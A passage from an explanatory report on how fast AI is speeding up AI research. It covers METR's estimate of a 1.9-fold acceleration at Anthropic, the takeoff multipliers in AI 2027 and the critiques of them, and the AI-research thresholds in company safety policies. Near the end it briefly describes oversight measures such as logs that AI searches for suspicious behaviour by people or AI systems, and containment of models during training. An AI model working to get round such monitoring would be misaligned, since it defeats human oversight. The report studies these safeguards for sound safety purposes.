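2. Fit one line to the models before a chosen date and another to the models after it.
3. Divide the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one.

For example, if scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards (invented numbers), the acceleration would be 1.9.

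Because the later period is short, a few new models can noticeably change the estimate. Anthropic's September system card for Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5, according to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Infobae reports that the card for the later Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR then calculated 1.9 with data that included newer, unreleased models.

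Anthropic's public wording could also have led readers to imagine a much smaller acceleration than the company estimated privately. In a public risk report from August, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and said that the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher but that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

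### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its own assessment on 5 November 2026. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

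The company also gave METR data that outsiders don't normally see. According to the list quoted by thezvi, this included benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, and surveys of staff in each team. The Indian Express reports that three of the unreleased models had finished training between July and October.

METR's headline figure of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) means that Anthropic made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in the year from October 2025. METR also gave several other figures:

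- With other reasonable choices in the analysis, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9.
- With models from all developers, it is 1.4.
- METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

The range from 1.1 to 2.9 matters because a confidence interval assumes the method is right, and some defensible methods here show almost no acceleration.

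METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Although AI still contributes mainly by assisting people, METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

Staff reported a 12-fold productivity gain in informal Slack polls. According to The Indian Express, that was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gives these polls little weight, but considers the surveys and interviews as a whole consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress.

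METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. That would suggest the computing limits described above aren't yet severe at Anthropic. But METR's understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in the conclusion.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. According to METR, Anthropic made many redactions, some of which were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

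Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and added that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The company planned to publish its own analysis within weeks.

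McCandlish's reason for secrecy is plausible, but it leaves outsiders to choose between examining the index estimate, for which METR itself gives wide ranges, and trusting METR's reading of evidence they can't see. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that even within METR there was some disagreement about the findings.

### Three doubts about the 1.9

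**Easily checked tasks.** The index covers well-specified tasks that a computer program or a language model can grade. Models may have improved much less on messy work, where a good result is harder to define. METR says its estimate could be too high for this reason.

This limits the 1.9 as evidence about AI in general, but perhaps less so about AI research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that any acceleration in AI could be limited to tasks that are easy to check, such as optimising algorithms. Better performance on such tasks could feed back into AI research even if it did little for other jobs. It would help less with choosing which problems to work on, because nobody can quickly check the answer.

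METR considered the possibility that progress was unusually slow between 2023 and 2025. It also considered why the estimate for all developers is only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the true earlier slope in the invented example were 12 points a year instead of 10, the acceleration would be 1.6.

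Some evidence counts against an industry-wide slow period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these models in 2024, within METR's comparison period. But Anthropic may not have followed the industry's trend.

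A single jump in scores can also look like a steeper slope. If scores normally rise by 10 points a year and one new model adds another 9, the year's total is 19, as if the pace had nearly doubled. thezvi concedes that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. The unreleased models do make a lasting change more likely, but one company built them within a few months of each other, so they may share the same few improvements.

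Attributing faster progress to AI takes judgement, because there is no version of Anthropic without AI to compare against. METR could rule out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but not new techniques, better data, extra staff or more experiments. Epoch AI's result shows that a new technique can speed up progress on its own.

The share of the acceleration due to AI matters as much as the slope. The table shows how many times faster progress is than it would be without the additional AI help, for different values of both.

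| Growth compared with the earlier period | Half due to AI | 80% due to AI | All due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.17 | 1.30 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 times | 1.31 | 1.61 | 1.9 |
| 3 times | 1.50 | 2.14 | 3 |

For example, if the pace is 1.9 times the earlier one and 80% of the increase is due to AI, then AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.18 times the earlier one, so AI multiplies the pace by 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or 1.61. This calculation also mixes two periods, since the 1.9 is an average since October 2025 while METR's 80% is for the acceleration today. And it leaves out any help AI gave before October 2025.

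### Fitting the two estimates together

The laboratory's 1.77 and the 1.61 in the table measure different kinds of progress, although the numbers are similar. Greenblatt's rule gives the speed of research. The index measures the resulting models, which also improve because companies train them with more compute.

If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year and training compute about 4.5-fold, roughly the trend since 2010, algorithms account for about 42% of the growth in capability. Making research 1.77 times as fast would then make the index rise only about 1.3 times as fast. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's central estimate.

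The calculation also works in reverse. Suppose METR is right that the index is growing 1.9 times as fast and that 80% of the increase comes from AI. If training compute grows no faster than before, AI would have to speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 2.7. Under Greenblatt's rule, that requires a researcher uplift of about 6. If algorithmic efficiency normally grows tenfold a year, algorithms contribute more of the growth, and an uplift of about 4 is enough.

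Kwa's central estimate from coding agents was 2.5, while Anthropic's staff reported about 6 for Mythos 5. The survey figures are probably too high, but Kwa's estimate covers only spring 2026 and excludes help with work other than code. AI may have become more useful since then, or the index may overstate how much the models have improved. AI might also help produce better training data, which this calculation counts as better algorithms.

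Much of this uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside a leading company. That growth rate determines whether Anthropic's researchers would need an uplift of 4 or 6, and whether the required gain per point is 7% or 15%. Cunningham and colleagues list it among the numbers that AI companies could feasibly publish.

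## Estimating the speedup from a capability that does not exist yet

METR estimated the acceleration at Anthropic from models the company had already trained. Many forecasts are about systems that nobody has built, so there are no scores to plot. The forecaster has to describe such a system, work out what a laboratory would do with it, and guess how much it would speed up research.

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, depends heavily on such guesses. In the scenario, a fictional company automates its own AI research and by the end of 2027 has AI far better than people at every kind of mental work. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives a median estimate of about a year to get there from AI that can do all of the company's coding.

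### The superhuman coder and what comes after it

The estimate in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) starts with a "superhuman coder". By definition, a company with this system could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. People would still choose the experiments.

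A hypothetical company with 500 engineers would therefore have 15,000 very fast agents. The definition specifies their number and speed, so a forecaster doesn't have to derive these from a percentile or a token count. However, it excludes a system that only matches the best engineer's coding skill and speed. Lifland estimated that meeting the speed and cost requirements alone would take about seven months of progress at the 2024 rate.

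The scenario has three later milestones:

- A **superhuman AI researcher** can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including choosing experiments, with the same advantages in speed and number.
- A **superintelligent AI researcher** is further above the company's best researcher than that person is above the median one, by a factor of two on a logarithmic scale. If the best researcher's work is worth 5 times the median researcher's, the AI's is worth 25 times the best researcher's, before counting its speed and its copies.
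- **Artificial superintelligence** has a similar lead over the best professional in every field of mental work.

### Dividing human years by a multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help, if staff and computers stayed the same. They also estimate AI's progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI's help. Dividing the human-only time by the multiplier gives the time the company would need with AI's help.

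| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone | Simulated years to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | 0.16 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

Take the first gap, which people would need four years to cross. With a constant multiplier of 5 it would take 0.8 years, and with a constant 25 it would take 0.16. Kokotajlo and Lifland let the multiplier rise exponentially from one value to the other, so it is about 11 when half the work is done. The time needed is then

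4 × (1 − 5/25) ÷ (5 × ln 5) ≈ 0.4 years,

or about five months. Their simulation gives a slightly lower median, 0.3 years, because it includes the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

The human-only times add up to more than a century. Nobody will ever observe them, since no leading company is going to do without AI for 19 years to see what happens. Kokotajlo and Lifland got the 19 from a simple model of diminishing returns:

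1. People take the equivalent of 10 years of research, at the 2025 rate, to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher.
2. They take another 5 years to match the best researcher, so total research grows by half, from 10 years to 15.
3. The next milestone is twice as far away on a logarithmic scale, so total research has to grow by half twice more. That makes 15 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 34 years, which is 19 more than 15.

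If step 2 took 10 years instead of 5, the answer would be 60 years instead of 19. Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 years for this gap, and the simulated time to cross it with AI's help ranges from about two weeks to 56 years. The one-year median is therefore very uncertain. It also assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario, whereas Lifland's own median for that arrival was 2030 as of April 2025.

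### Where the multipliers come from

With a superhuman coder, a company could write the code for its experiments perhaps 100 times as fast. It would still have to wait for results and decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore guess how much the company could gain in other ways from having almost unlimited code:

- It could give all its computing power to its most valuable project, which would no longer stop while people wrote code (1.5 to 3 times faster).
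- It could redesign research around smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times).
- It could find bugs in advance and stop failed experiments early (1.2 to 2 times).
- It could test more things in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5 times).
- It might lose something because identical agents have identical blind spots (0.8 to 1 times).

Multiplied together, these give about 5.8, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5.

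A similar list for the superhuman AI researcher gives a multiplier of 417, but they reject it because it "feels too high" and rely instead on two calculations from surveys.

One estimate starts with six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work 60% as fast with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40%, because research at leading companies needs more computing power, and extrapolate to 22% for a thirtieth. A researcher working 30 times as fast has a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of work, so progress would be about 7 times as fast (30 × 0.22). They multiply this by 3 for the extra copies and by 2.5 for the higher skill, then roughly halve it for lack of diversity, which gives a 26-fold speedup. With the researchers' original 60%, the same steps would have given a speedup of about 50-fold.

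For the other calculation, five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how much faster AI would progress if everyone at their company had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast. Their average answer was about 5 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this, because only about half of current progress comes from software, and multiply by the same 2.5 for skill. The result is 24, so they choose 25.

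The agreement between 26 and 24 gives only limited support to either figure, because both include the factor of 2.5 and several other guessed adjustments. The five employees also estimated the gains from particular improvements, such as better debugging. The product of these estimates was about 14, nearly three times their direct answer. People seem to overestimate the total when they combine separate advantages, perhaps because the advantages overlap. The estimate of 5 for the superhuman coder comes from the same kind of list, and Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the failure of this approach at the next milestone is a reason to lower that estimate.

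The highest multipliers depend on estimates from eight of the forecasters' friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median estimate was that a company would progress 6.25 times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one, rather than its median one. If they matched the best one only in research taste, the estimate was 3.25 times. A superintelligent researcher is above the best human by twice the gap between the median and best researchers, so the multiplier rises by 3.25², or roughly 10, from 25 to 250. This assumes that gains in skill beyond the human range speed up research as much as gains within it. For artificial superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply by another 8.

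### The dispute over Amdahl's law

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a blog post, objects that multipliers this large are possible only if AI speeds up nearly everything. Besides running experiments, building a better model involves collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and some of this will be harder to automate than the rest.

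Under Amdahl's law, a multiplier of 25 requires AI to speed up at least 96% of the original work. For a multiplier of 2,000, work left at human speed can take at most 0.05% of the original time, or about 72 seconds of a 40-hour week.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated a version of this objection. They argued that even if carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up, progress could still more than double if AI picks much more valuable experiments. The blog post argues that this reasoning holds when progress is the product of two factors, but research consists of many activities, and better choices can't make up for delays in all of them. It adds that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AI may acquire late.

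*Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* reports a different answer from Greenblatt, who takes each milestone to describe the AI's weakest relevant ability. A superhuman AI researcher has to beat people at every part of AI research, including whichever part would otherwise slow down the rest. Since it is also 30 times as fast, no part of the work stays at human speed. The objector accepted this and withdrew the argument about Amdahl's law for milestones that AI has already reached.

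This moves the disagreement from the multiplier to the date. Greenblatt thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably have to compete with the best human experts at basically everything except vision. An AI that sped up 95% of the work enormously and the rest not at all would make research at most 20 times as fast, and it wouldn't count as reaching the milestone. The "four years" of human-only work must then be enough to automate the last 5%, whatever that turns out to include. The objector said the broader definition might justify a longer estimate. Lifland expects a shorter delay because he thinks an AI that can manage months of coding will need planning skills that transfer to other work.

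The reply also doesn't remove the limit on computing power, because even a perfect researcher has to wait for experiments. One commenter thought that much better taste and perfect implementation could make a given amount of computing power more than 100 times as useful. The commenter argued that a typical employee is probably 10 times worse than the best at using computing power, and that nothing suggests the gains stop at the best human. Like the multiplier of 250, this estimate is extrapolated from differences between people.

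### A new model with smaller early speedups

The forecasters replaced this method eight months later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead calculates AI's contribution to research from coding ability, research taste, computing power and staff numbers as they change over time. It still extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate when AI will automate coding.

It also lowers the requirements for the milestones. The new main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff using 5% of the company's computing power. The automated coder has to produce as much as those people would without AI, but not 30 times as much per agent. The term "superhuman AI researcher" is unchanged, but the system no longer needs to be 30 times as fast or 30 times as numerous. An April 2025 forecast for the "superhuman AI researcher" therefore refers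 to a much more productive system than a December forecast does.

To compare the models fairly, the AI Futures Project also used the new one to predict the old superhuman coder. With Lifland's median parameters the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone, for two reasons:

- The old model had treated a lasting doubling of research productivity as a lasting doubling of the growth rate. It ignored the fact that improvements get harder to find.
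- It had also assumed that an AI halfway to a superhuman coder provides half of the speedup on a logarithmic scale. If AI starts at a multiplier of 1.1 and the superhuman coder has 5, the halfway system would have about 2.3. The new model gives lower values in between. About half of this difference came from a bug in the old model.

The other three years came from slower expected growth in staff and computing power, from counting experimental compute as an input, and from new parameter values. The forecasters changed their minds more because of corrections to the model than because of evidence about AI, which is a reason for caution about any single version of the model, including the current one.

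Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate from a series of good coding uplift studies, but no one has run one every six months for the past few years. With that series, a forecaster could see how the speedup grows as AI improves, instead of guessing its value at a distant milestone.

The new model no longer gives each milestone after full automation a fixed multiplier. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends largely on whether AI's research taste improves fast enough to offset ideas getting harder to find. The AI Futures Project uses the term "taste-only singularity" for the case where each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the last, even without more computing power or better coding.

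With Lifland's median parameters this doesn't happen, since each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before. But the parameters are uncertain, and it does happen in 38% of his simulations. Progress can still be fast without it, because the model allows companies to keep adding computers.

### What TasteVal does to the forecast

Estimates of how fast AI's research taste improves used to rely on judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn instead used the trend from TasteVal, their test of research taste. Since December 2025, the leading models' compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026 implied a doubling about every 8 points.

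| | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of artificial superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
| Chance of artificial superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

(The 51% isn't an update of the earlier 38%, because Lifland and Kokotajlo use different parameters.)

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". The calculation assumes that, for each point of general capability, taste improves as much in a leading company's research as it does on TasteVal. But leading companies run many large experiments at once, often without the quick, reliable scores that TasteVal provides. The calculation also assumes that the ability to choose a problem, which TasteVal doesn't test, improves at the same rate.

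The growth rate on TasteVal would apply to real research even if models were, say, only half as good at it, as long as they improved equally fast at both. The result would be wrong if models were improving mainly at the kind of tuning that raises quick scores.

Even TasteVal provides only limited evidence for a faster rate. The 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 4.6 runs from 3.1 to 8.8, which includes Kokotajlo's original figure. Before December 2025, the compute multiplier doubled every 15.7 points, about half as fast as his parameters imply. TasteVal therefore supports a higher chance of a taste-only singularity only if recent models, which span less than a year, are a better guide to the future rate than models from the previous two and a half years.

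Jaffe and Sherburn also added taste to the economic model by Cunningham and colleagues. If AI directed all experiments and the company spent nothing on human researchers, the acceleration would sustain itself for most plausible values of the return to better researchers, which is uncertain. If a third of research spending still went to people, the acceleration would sustain itself only for the upper half of those values, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. So the result depends on assuming that the company has already automated its research.

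### Asking people for the number

A forecaster can also ask people to estimate the speedup directly. In an informal survey in late 2024, four researchers at leading AI companies gave a median estimate that AI research was going 1.15 times as fast as it would without any AI from after 2022. This estimate covers only AI that already existed, so it is a starting point for forecasts. Lifland and Jurkovic report Jurkovic's similar guess that AI from 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

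In the pilot study mentioned at the start of this report, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters about a possible future threefold acceleration in "effective compute". Growth in effective compute between two models is the factor by which developers would have had to increase the older model's computing power to match the newer model's performance with the older algorithms. If the newer model used twice the computing power and its algorithms were twice as efficient, effective compute grew fourfold.

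The two groups gave probabilities of 20% and 8% that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

That is a higher threshold than a progress multiplier of 3. Suppose computing power grew 4.5-fold a year between 2018 and 2024 and algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year. Effective compute then grew 13.5-fold a year, or about 6 million-fold in six years. To achieve the same growth in two years, effective compute would have to grow about 2,500-fold a year. If computing power still grew 4.5-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow about 550-fold a year, which is 5.7 times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale. A superhuman coder with a multiplier of 5 would fall slightly short.

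The participants also gave probabilities for cases in which AI reaches various human-relative thresholds:

- Beating people at day-long research tasks made little difference, since many participants already expected this by 2027.
- Beating people at open-ended, month-long research projects raised the superforecasters' median from 8% to 18% but left the experts' almost unchanged, at 20.5%.
- If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

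So the choice of threshold affected the answer, and the difference between month-long projects and the whole job was especially large for the experts. But there were so few participants that one or two people could have moved either median considerably.

**What later measurements can be compared with.** METR's November 2026 figure for Anthropic, 1.9, looks as if it should show whether these estimates were right. The three numbers measure different things:

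| | Survey of four researchers | Forecasting pilot | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | 1.15 | 8–20% chance of a factor of 3 | 1.9 |
| What gets faster | AI research | Growth in effective compute | Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores |
| Compared with | Research without AI from after 2022 | 2018 to 2024 | March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Period | Late 2024 | Any two years before 2029 | From October 2025 |
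| Cause | AI only | Any | Any |

The closest later equivalent to the 1.15 is the 2.7 that comes from converting METR's figures into a speedup of algorithmic progress due to AI. The 1.15 could still have been exactly right for late 2024, because AI has improved a great deal since. The 2.7 suggests that AI's contribution has grown considerably, but dividing it by 1.15 wouldn't show by how much, because its baseline is a period when AI was already helping and it includes all the uncertainty in the 1.9.

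The pilot's forecast is open until the end of 2028. Anthropic's figure of 1.9 can't be compared directly with the threshold of 3, because the baselines differ. If progress in METR's comparison period was already 1.5 times as fast as between 2018 and 2024 (an invented figure), Anthropic's recent pace would be about 2.9 times the 2018–2024 pace. But that pace would have to last two years to meet the threshold, and a rise in benchmark scores is not the same as a rise in effective compute.

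The experts and superforecasters in the pilot disagreed much more about what a threefold acceleration would do to the world. The experts generally took it to imply AGI, and expected AGI to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters doubted this, partly because of technical and physical barriers, which also matter for any forecast about research outside AI.

### A century of technology in a decade

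*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. It starts from parity, the point at which AI contributes as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would. It then estimates how much research effort would have to grow over the following decade to produce that much progress.

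The calculation uses the same kind of growth equation as Cunningham and colleagues, with λ = 0.75 (the discount for adding effort all at once) and β = 2.4 (how quickly ideas get harder to find):

1. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In the model this produces technological growth of 1.25% a year (0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4).
2. To make progress ten times as fast immediately, effort has to jump by a factor of 21.5, which is 10^(1/0.75).
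3. To keep it ten times as fast, effort then has to grow by 40% a year, or 29-fold over the decade.

Together these make an increase of about 620-fold, or nearly a doubling every year. The increase is far larger in Forethought's conservative scenario, even though it assumes that after parity, AI developers can't scale up training any further and AI doesn't accelerate its own improvement. Algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the computing power for running AI doubles, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. In the model, technology improves 50-fold, which would take over 300 years at the current rate (ln 50 ÷ 0.0125 ≈ 313).

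The estimated speedup assumes that AI will reach parity, which Forethought considers likely within two decades, and that more thinking can replace the other things research needs. New drugs require trials in people, and particle physics requires accelerators. A million extra researchers could design a better trial, but it would still take years of following patients to learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks.

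Forethought replies that researchers could get much more from each experiment, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. It also argues that overall progress is an average, so fast progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for a lack of progress in medicine. This second argument depends on what counts as progress. The model's 1.25% is productivity growth across the whole economy, and a century's worth of new mathematics wouldn't produce a century's worth of productivity growth until people had found uses for it.

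The other crucial assumption is that λ stays at 0.75 however many researchers there are. A ten-million-fold increase in effort would then speed up progress by a factor of about 180,000, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Trammell suggests an alternative in which λ falls as the workforce grows, and the same increase in effort speeds up progress by a factor of only about 13. Forethought concedes that if ideas also get harder to find, it is no longer clear that a century of progress would fit into a decade.

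## How AI companies use these thresholds in safety policies

When AI companies write safety policies, they have to decide how good at AI research a future system would have to be to need stronger precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes AI research because AI that greatly accelerated it could bring every other danger in the policy, such as help with biological weapons, much sooner.

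The companies compare AI with a type of worker, with the cost of a human team, or with an earlier rate of progress. Some thresholds combine two of these.

### The wording of the thresholds

**OpenAI.** The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if either it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or OpenAI makes a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

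The High and Critical levels are far apart. If each assistant counts as one more researcher, the High level doubles the number of researchers. Under the square-root rule, doubling gives a researcher uplift of 1.4, which makes research about 1.2 times as fast under Greenblatt's rule for fixed computing power. The Critical level requires research to go five times as fast. A company whose progress had tripled would therefore still be at the High level, along with one whose progress had sped up by a fifth.

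OpenAI may already have passed the High level. In the poll described earlier, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model, which is nearly the same comparison the threshold uses.

**Anthropic.** Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026. Anthropic can cross its threshold for automated research in two ways. One is to have models that could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

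- Anthropic has to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the baseline rate.
- The baseline is the faster of two rates: the one Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and the fastest it has seen without them over at least three generations of models.
- It has to be plausible that automated research, as opposed to more staff or computing power, is responsible for a substantial part of the doubling.
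- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration has to seem likely.

A footnote illustrates doubling with a case in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold over some period. Effective compute then grows ninefold, and doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth in the same period. Anthropic adds that this isn't the same as doubling researchers' productivity. It is much harder, because if computing power still grew threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three times the usual pace (27 = 3³). Greenblatt's rule implies that this would take a researcher uplift of about 7.

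The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two thresholds. AI reaches the first when Google's use of it has substantially accelerated AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate, and the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

### What a company has to do after crossing one

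At OpenAI's High level, a model needs stronger security against theft. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even for a model it has no plans to release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the company had not yet specified these safeguards. Until OpenAI specifies them, the framework requires it to halt further development.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold in another field, cybersecurity. The company said this had made its work on monitoring and containing models during training more urgent.

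Google DeepMind reviews the argument that a system is safe before releasing it. For its AI-research thresholds, it also reviews this argument before using the system at large scale internally.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were stricter. They listed the safeguards required at each capability level, and Anthropic committed to pausing development if it didn't have them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's plans include ambitious security research and central logs of all critical AI development work, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems.

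The recommendations for the industry are more demanding. A developer past the threshold should be able to argue convincingly that even a leading state could not steal its models and cause a catastrophe with them. It should be able to make a similar argument about its own insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard if other developers don't. It argues that pausing while less careful developers continued might make the world less safe.

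Crossing the threshold still has some firm consequences. If a risk report covers a model past the threshold, and redactions prevent outsiders from judging its conclusions, Anthropic must show nearly all of the report to an external reviewer who can publish criticism. Anthropic must also delay development until it can make a strong safety argument, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It may never have that evidence when several companies have similar capabilities.

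### Which thresholds can be tested in advance

| Threshold | Compared with | When the company could know |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | An engineer assisting each researcher | After staff have tried the model |
| OpenAI, Critical (first way) | A research scientist | Partly in advance, from tests |
| OpenAI, Critical (second way) | Five times the pace of 2024 | After several months at that pace |
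| Anthropic, replacement | Its whole research staff, at up to five times the cost | Partly in advance, from tests of parts of the job |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Twice the fastest earlier pace, and twice the pace expected without AI | After several models, or earlier by forecast |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Any team working on AI, at similar cost | Partly in advance, from tests and trials on single projects |
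| Google DeepMind, acceleration | About twice the pace of 2020–2024 | After the acceleration |

Thresholds that compare a model with one worker are the easiest to test. A company can give a new model a few weeks of an entry-level researcher's assignments and have senior staff judge the results. It can measure running costs in the same trial, although a cost per task means little if people have to repair the work.

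Replacing a whole staff is much harder to test. As with Cotra's milestones, a full test would mean sending people home.

A company can't measure the rate of progress before it has used the model. Because Anthropic's wording includes "expect", the company can act earlier, but it is then relying on a forecast like those described in the previous section.

For AI research, testing a model before its public release may be too late, because the model can speed up research as soon as the company's own researchers use it. Anthropic's staff were working with models more capable than any the company had released. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research than those it has publicly analysed.

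### A staff survey as evidence

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy had a lower threshold, which a model crossed if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the entry-level threshold. In its risk report that month, the company argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence included a survey of staff who used the model.

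METR reviewed this argument and published its findings in May. It found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the small sample, the way Anthropic framed the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR's own research had shown how badly people answer such questions.

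The miscounted response probably matters least. If, for illustration, 20 people took part and all answered no, the share of all staff who would have said yes could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. With 19 answers, it could be as high as 15%.

METR's more important objection was that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it, which Anthropic's argument had not considered. A researcher who works three times as fast with a model may correctly say that it couldn't replace them. If this were true of everyone at the company, a survey about replacement would not detect the speedup, though by Greenblatt's rule research would be 1.8 times as fast as before.

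METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic could not have known most of this when it released the model. From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

By the time the review appeared, Opus 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's most capable model. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that neither the report nor METR's review applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released in April.

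### Moving from replacement to acceleration

Anthropic's February rewrite included an acceleration threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean either doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate at which AI improves. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate at which AI improves.

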